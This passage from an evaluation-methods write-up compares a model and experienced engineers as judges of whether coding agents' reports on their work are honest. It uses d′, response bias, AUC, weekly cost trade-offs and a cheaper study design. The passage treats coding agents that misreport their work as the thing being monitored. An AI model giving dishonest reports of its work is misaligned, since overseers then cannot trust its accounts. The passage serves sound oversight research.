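| 4 | 18 | 1 | 24 | 9 | 2.13 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 | 22 | 5 | 1.16 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 21 | 3 | 23 | 11 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| 7 | 16 | 4 | 21 | 13 | 1.29 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 14 | 0 | 23 | 6 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| 9 | 19 | 7 | 24 | 9 | 1.23 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| Total or mean | 165 of 250 | 35 of 250 | 225 of 250 | 90 of 250 | 1.53 | 1.63 |

Overall accuracy was nearly equal, at 77% for the model and 76% for the engineers. The model caught 90% of the dishonest reports, compared with 66% for the engineers, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of the honest reports as dishonest, compared with 14% for the engineers. Results on the dishonest reports alone would therefore overstate the model's advantage.

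The first batch shows how the calculation works. With the Hautus correction, the engineer's hit rate is 17.5 ÷ 26 = .673 and the false-alarm rate is 2.5 ÷ 26 = .096, so

d′ = z(.673) − z(.096) = 0.45 + 1.30 = 1.75

The model's rates on the same reports are .788 and .288, which give a d′ of 0.80 + 0.56 = 1.36. The model's d′ is 0.39 lower in this batch.

The model is ahead by 0.10 on average across the ten batches, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.53. The standard error is 0.53 ÷ √10 = 0.17. With only ten differences, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the margin is 0.38 and the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.48.

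The evaluators calculate response bias, c, in the same way. It averages 0.35 for the engineers, who lean towards trusting a report, and −0.46 for the model, which leans towards accusing. The gap is 0.81 ± 0.18, so the difference in bias is clear even though the difference in ability isn't.

The AUC provides a check on d′ in case the variances are unequal, as they were for the models that Cacioli tested. If the ratings give a mean AUC of .85 for the engineers and .87 for the model, a difference of .02 ± .05, the AUCs support the same conclusion as d′.

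The results support a claim such as "On reports by three coding agents, the model and experienced engineers without AI assistance were about equally good at telling dishonest reports from honest ones (difference in d′ 0.10 in the model's favour, 95% interval −0.28 to 0.48), but the model called reports dishonest more readily." The full write-up would also give the time and token limits.

The evaluators can say "about equally good" only because the whole interval lies within the limit of 0.5 that they set beforehand. If the interval had run from −0.7 to 0.9, they could have said only that the study didn't settle which was better.

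### When the decision matters more than d′

A company that can't change its model's threshold has good reason to judge the model by how many reports it correctly flags or passes, rather than by d′. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guide from the international network of government evaluators, makes a similar point about hiring software. One employer may want to avoid missing strong candidates, which calls for high recall, while another may want to filter out unqualified ones, which calls for high precision.

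The table of counts has the information the manager needs. Suppose agents write 1,000 reports a week and 5% are dishonest. If the judges behaved as they did in the test, the weekly results would be as follows.

| | Engineers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest reports caught, out of 50 | 33 | 45 |
| Honest reports flagged, out of 950 | 133 | 342 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 12% |

The model catches 12 more dishonest reports and wrongly flags 209 more honest ones, so its decisions are better only if missing a dishonest report is more than about 17 times as bad as flagging an honest one. That could be true for software that controls a power station but not for an internal website. This comparison also leaves out the cost of the judges themselves, which could heavily favour the model.

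If the company can change the model's threshold, it can match the engineers' false alarm rate. The model should then catch about 71% of the dishonest reports, close to the engineers' 66%. The evaluators would have to choose the new threshold on one set of reports and test it on another.

The weekly figures may be off because the engineers and the model were told that about half the test reports were dishonest. Both might judge fewer reports dishonest if told the true share, 5%. A company that wants to measure decisions directly should use the real prompt and the real mix of reports, but an engineer would then have to read 500 reports to see 25 dishonest ones, about ten times as many as with the test mix.

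### A cheaper version

Even the balanced study takes 50 hours of expert time, at six minutes for each of 500 reports. NAAIMES notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources and need to weigh thoroughness against cost. The trial guidelines also say that some teams will struggle to meet the requirements, but they reject partial adoption because the requirements depend on one another. For example, a plan to compare subgroups is of little use if the sample is too small.

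That position is too strict for human baselines, because even a study with three engineers can take several of the most important precautions. Asking people and the model the same question, scoring their answers in the same way, and publishing hits and false alarms instead of accuracy alone take no extra expert time. Including both honest and dishonest reports needn't add any either, because the evaluators can replace half the dishonest reports with honest ones.

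Suppose three engineers each judge 60 reports, half of them dishonest. That takes 18 hours instead of 50. The margin of error on the difference in d′ would be about ± 0.5 for these three engineers, but about ± 1.3 for engineers in general, because three people reveal little about how much engineers vary. The evaluators could therefore report how the model compared with three named or described experts, but could draw conclusions about the profession only if the gap were very large. Dropping the 0–100 ratings would save a little more time, but the evaluators would lose the AUC and the check on unequal variances that it provides.

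Replacing the engineers with students would also save money, but it would change the claim the study could support. The study would then have no expert baseline, however many students took part.

The evaluators can also recruit in stages, starting with three engineers and adding more only if the result is too uncertain to guide the company's decision. Before they start, they have to set the stopping rule and plan how the analysis will adjust for repeated looks at the data, because stopping as soon as the model appears to win would make false positives more common. If they keep the reports private and store each engineer's answers, a later team can add engineers to the same baseline or test a new model on the same reports without paying for the first 18 hours again.
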